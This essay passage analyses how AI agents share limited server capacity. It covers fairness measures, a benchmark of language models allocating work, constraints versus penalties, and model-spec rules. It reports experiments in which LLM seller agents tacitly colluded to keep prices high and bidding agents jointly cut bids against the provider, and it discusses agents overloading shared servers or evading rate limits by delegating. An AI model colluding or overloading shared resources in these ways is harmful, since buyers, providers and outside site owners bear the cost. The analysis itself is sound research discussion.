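The product is a measure of *proportional fairness*, which the mathematician Frank Kelly proposed in the 1990s for dividing the capacity of communication networks. A division is proportionally fair if, for a switch to any other possible division, the agents' percentage gains and losses add up to zero or less. In a switch from 8, 6, 2, 2, 2 to equal shares, the first agent loses 50% and the second loses 33%, but the other three gain 100% each, so the sum is +217%. The reverse switch has a sum of zero. The division with the highest product is always proportionally fair.

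Three units each leaves a quarter of the capacity idle, and only the worst-off measure ranks it above 8, 6, 2, 2, 2. All three divisions stay within the load limit, as would one in which nobody gets anything. In Mori and Johnson's game, for example, an agent too cautious to ever make a request would help prevent overload but never get served. A good outcome therefore has to meet the load limit, but the operator still needs a measure to choose among the outcomes that meet it.

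The measures differ more when agents get different amounts of value from each unit of the resource. Suppose one agent produces a value of 3 from each unit, while the other four produce a value of 1. The table shows the best division of 20 units under each measure.

| What the objective maximises | Units for the productive agent | Units for each other agent | Payoff of the productive agent | Payoff of each other agent | Total payoff |
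|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 20.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| Sum of square roots of payoffs | 8.6 | 2.9 | 25.7 | 2.9 | 37.1 |
| Product of payoffs | 4.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 28.0 |
| Lowest payoff | 1.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 23.1 |

Maximising the total payoff gives every unit to one agent. If the objective is instead to maximise the lowest payoff, that agent gets the fewest units, because it needs fewer than the others to reach the same payoff, and the total falls by more than half.

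If the agents report these values themselves, the choice of measure also affects their incentive to be honest. An agent gains by exaggerating what a unit is worth to it when the measure is the total, and by understating it when the measure is the lowest payoff. Neither lie changes the result when the measure is the product, because tripling one agent's payoffs triples the product for every division and doesn't change how the divisions rank. This makes proportional fairness attractive when an operator can't check what agents report, though it also ignores real differences in need.

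The choice of measure can also change which outcome of an experiment is better. In the graphics-processor test by Huang and colleagues, the alliance of agents A and C finished two jobs and left B with nothing. Without promotions, all three agents would complete their first stage, but none would finish its job. The alliance is therefore better by the number of finished jobs. It is worse by money, because the three agents end with a total of $940, compared with $1,500 without promotions, and the poorest has $180, compared with $500.

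An operator also has to decide whether to count agents or people, since a measure that counts agents favours users who run many of them. An objective that covers many periods needs a weight on later service, like the discount factor in the electricity experiment.

### How language models divide work

An operator could let a language model allocate the resource instead of writing down a measure. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 models as allocators. The allocator gives questions one at a time to 12 recipients, which are smaller language models of unequal ability. The experiment treats each question as an opportunity to work, so a recipient is better off the more questions it receives. The experiment uses 63 sequences of 50 questions, and a run lasts about 100 rounds because the allocator can pass a failed question to another recipient.

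*Efficiency* is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. *Fairness* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2n² · average x),

where xᵢ is the number of questions that recipient i received and n is the number of recipients. For the division 8, 6, 2, 2, 2, the Gini coefficient is 0.32 and fairness is 0.68. If only k of the 12 recipients get questions, and they get equal numbers, fairness is k/12. A fairness of 0.5 is thus as unequal as leaving out half the group.

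The overall score multiplies fairness by efficiency, so an allocator can't do well by ignoring either. The table shows some of the models and three simple rules. The overall scores don't exactly equal the product of the fairness and efficiency columns, probably because they are averages over many runs.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: next question to whoever has had the fewest | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
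| Rule: next question to one of the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| Rule: pick at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Which model did best depended on the measure. Kimi-K2 was the fairest, Hunyuan-TurboS was the most efficient, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 had the highest score. General ability was a poor predictor of these results, since GPT-5 with high reasoning came second in a public chatbot ranking but last here.

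Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian preference, meaning they put the group's output ahead of equality. The comparison with the simple rules suggests instead that the models allocate poorly. Every model was less fair than random choice, yet none reached more than 57% of the second rule's efficiency. Fifteen of the 20 models scored below random choice. GPT-5 was half as fair as random choice and produced only a little more output.

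This may be partly because the allocators trusted reputations. Each started with the recipients' public ratings, and the models at the top of the chatbot ranking followed these ratings more closely than the best allocators did. The comparison also favours the rules because they use complete running totals, while the models saw only the last three rounds.

The models' balance between fairness and efficiency shifted easily. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to a single sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. In tests on ten of the models, prompts that promised rewards for equality or threatened penalties for inequality each raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6 to 7 points. Appeals to social norms raised fairness by only 0.03, and appeals to fairness as a value in itself raised it by only 0.02. None of these prompts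 made any model as fair as random choice.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may allocate better, but an operator who already knows which division is right can write it as a rule. The fairness rule outscored all 20 models using only a count of past assignments and, to break ties, each recipient's efficiency so far.

### The limit as a constraint or a penalty

An objective can include a limit on load as a *constraint* or a *penalty*. A constraint rules out any outcome above the limit, however good it is otherwise. Huang and colleagues define capacity this way in their general model, with a separate limit for each resource. A penalty allows load above the limit but subtracts from the outcome's value.

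A *Lagrange multiplier* connects the two. It is the price per unit that makes agents choose by themselves what the constraint would have imposed. Take the sum of square roots as the measure of welfare, with the constraint that the five agents' requests add up to at most 20. The method replaces the constraint with a price p on each unit and maximises

√x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃ + √x₄ + √x₅ − p · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 20).

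Each request now appears in its own separate terms, so each agent can maximise √x − p · x without knowing what the others do. One more unit adds 1/(2√x) to the first term and costs p, and the two are equal when

x = 1/(4p²).

With p = 0.25, each agent requests 4 units and the load is exactly 20. The multiplier also measures what extra capacity is worth. With 21 units instead of 20, the best possible sum of square roots rises by almost 0.25, from 10 to 10.247.

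A provider that doesn't know the agents' payoffs can find the price by trial, raising it when the server is too full and lowering it when capacity is idle:

new p = old p + 0.002 · (load − 20).

If the provider starts at a price of 0.20, the load is 31.3, then falls to 25.2, 23.0 and 21.9 over the next three periods. The server is overloaded the whole time, so the provider would also need an enforced limit while it searches for the right price. That price also depends on which agents are using the server. If a sixth agent joins and the price stays at 0.25, the load rises to 24, and the price must rise to about 0.27 to bring it back to 20. A constraint would have held the load at 20 throughout.

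A penalty can also apply only to the excess, as in the first five-agent game, where each unit above 20 does 1.6 of damage. The multiplier in that game is 1, because one more unit of capacity adds 1 to welfare. Any such penalty larger than the multiplier has the same effect as the constraint, so a planner who maximised W would stop at 20. With a penalty of 0.9 per unit, the planner would overload the server.

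Penalties work well when harm grows gradually and somebody can estimate it. They allow exceptions, such as the urgent job worth 2 per unit, which raised welfare even though it caused 1.6 of damage. A constraint is safer when the harm is sudden, hard to reverse or hard to estimate. Suppose capacity is 20 units on nine days out of ten and 16 on the other, nobody knows which day has the lower capacity, and any overload stops the service for the whole day. Agents that always request 20 units average 18 a day, while agents that always request 16 get 16. Maximising the average therefore means requesting 20 and having an outage one day in ten.

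That may be wrong if the outage also harms people outside the group. If their harm is equivalent to L units, the average becomes 18 − 0.1L, which is below 16 whenever L is more than 20. An operator who can estimate L can use it as a penalty, and one who can't but suspects it is large has good reason to impose 16 as a constraint.

### When the collective is too small

Agents can fully serve a group's interests and still harm people outside it. Huang and colleagues tested whether sellers would drift into *tacit collusion*, in which competitors keep prices high without agreeing to. Three agents sell identical goods that cost them 10 each. In each of ten rounds, they can send one another non-binding messages, and they post their prices at the same time. The seller with the lowest price gets the sale, and sellers who tie split the profit.

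The goal in every prompt was to maximise one's own total profit, and no prompt mentioned coordination. A run counted as collusion if prices rose over the ten rounds or if the sale price stayed at 15 or above.

| Prompt | Runs with collusion |
|---|---|
| Rules and goal only | 1 of 5 |
| With advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| With the same advice and a patient, reward-seeking persona | 3 of 5 |

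Huang and colleagues suggest that collusion will become more likely as agents become more capable and more humanlike. Their experiment found too few cases of collusion to show this. If the last two prompts had no effect on collusion, all three cases would still fall under one of them by chance about one time in six. The experiment also didn't vary capability. Their formal definition of collusion requires that sellers respond to undercutting in a way that makes it unprofitable, but they tested only prices.

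The experiment shows how a collective objective can go wrong. If all three sellers charge 15, they make a profit of 5 in each round, or 50 over the run, whereas competition would drive their profit towards zero. An objective that adds up only the sellers' payoffs would therefore reward collusion. Including the buyers doesn't fully solve this, because a buyer who would purchase at either price loses exactly what the sellers gain from the higher one, and the total stays the same. The total would fall only if the higher price drove some buyers away. Otherwise, the objective would also have to consider who gets the money. Similarly, the two bidding agents that cut their bids together gained at the expense of the capacity provider.

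A company that trains its own agents on a team reward can create the same problem on a shared server. Suppose ten agents play the first game and five of them belong to one company, which rewards each for the five agents' combined payoff. One more unit above capacity earns the team 1 and costs it half of the 1.6 in damage, a gain of 0.2. Welfare for all ten falls by 0.6. The five agents overload the server although each gives full weight to its teammates. In general, a team with m of the n agents gains

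1 − 1.6 · m/n

from an extra unit, so it has no reason to stop until it includes at least 62.5% of the agents that bear the damage.

### The user's task and everyone else's

A user generally wants an agent to put the user's task first. The owner of a server and the other people who depend on it want the agent to hold back when the server is busy. AI developers publish documents on how their models should handle such conflicts.

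In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version of the Model Spec built around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent, and the others include harm minimisation and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Both values apply to an agent that floods a small website, because the outage it causes is foreseeable. But neither sets a limit on requests or a rule for dividing 20 units among five users.

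OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions from OpenAI above those from developers, and developers' above users', and gives tool output no authority by default. A provider that runs the model can therefore set rules for its own servers, but a website's request to slow down would reach the agent as tool output. The agent could use the request as information, but would need another reason to comply, such as the aim of preventing serious harm to "users or others", and a short slowdown of the site may not count as serious.

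Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the hierarchy is essentially the same in the new version, with one exception that bears on shared resources. The principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects has moved from root level to user level, so users can now override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but passes on another model's opinion that it makes no practical difference. Other rules in the new version favour restraint, including that a model should treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a simulation, and that it shouldn't get around restrictions by delegating. If a rate limit counts as a restriction, an agent that reaches it may not pass its remaining requests to a second agent.

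Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. In its summary, Anthropic names three "principals": Anthropic itself, the operators that build on its API, and end users. The owner of an outside website or database is usually none of these, so Claude has to consider the owner's interests under the other values that the constitution weighs against helpfulness. Anthropic also grants that clear rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate than good judgement, but says they have drawbacks too. Predictability matters a lot on a shared server, because if each copy of a model judges for itself how far to hold back, copies that reason alike may all hold back at once or all press on.

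There is a good case for putting the user first. An agent knows its own user's needs far better than those of strangers, so it may misjudge the common good. A user who pays for an assistant may also object if it quietly slows down for other people's benefit. The new Model Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. And if one agent holds back, less restrained agents may just use the capacity it frees, as in the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated. On this view, the infrastructure's owner should set limits or prices, and the agent should do the best it can for its user within them.

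But that division of labour depends on an owner who can enforce the limits. Small public websites often can't, which is why crawlers could take some of them offline. Users may also have reason to accept limits on their own agents. In the first five-agent game with a cap of 8 units, each user gets 1.6 if every agent puts its user first and 4 if all of them hold back. Users could therefore support a rule that restrains every agent, even if they would prefer an exception for their own. This argument doesn't extend to outsiders, because users gain nothing when their agents protect a website they will never visit again. The case for protecting outsiders has to rest on a duty not to harm them.

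An agent can give its user's welfare considerably more weight than strangers' welfare and still show restraint. If four agents have requested 16 units and the fifth asks for 8 instead of 4, its user gains 2.72 and the others lose 5.12 between them. The fifth agent could therefore weight its user's gain up to 1.88 times as heavily as the others' loss and still stop at 4.

A reasonable compromise is for the agent to pursue the user's task while staying within the owner's published limits and avoiding serious harm to outsiders. When a limit is slowing the work, the agent should tell the user, who can then pay for priority, wait or go elsewhere. These constraints protect others only if the user can't switch them off with an instruction, since that would leave the decision to the person who gains from the extra requests.
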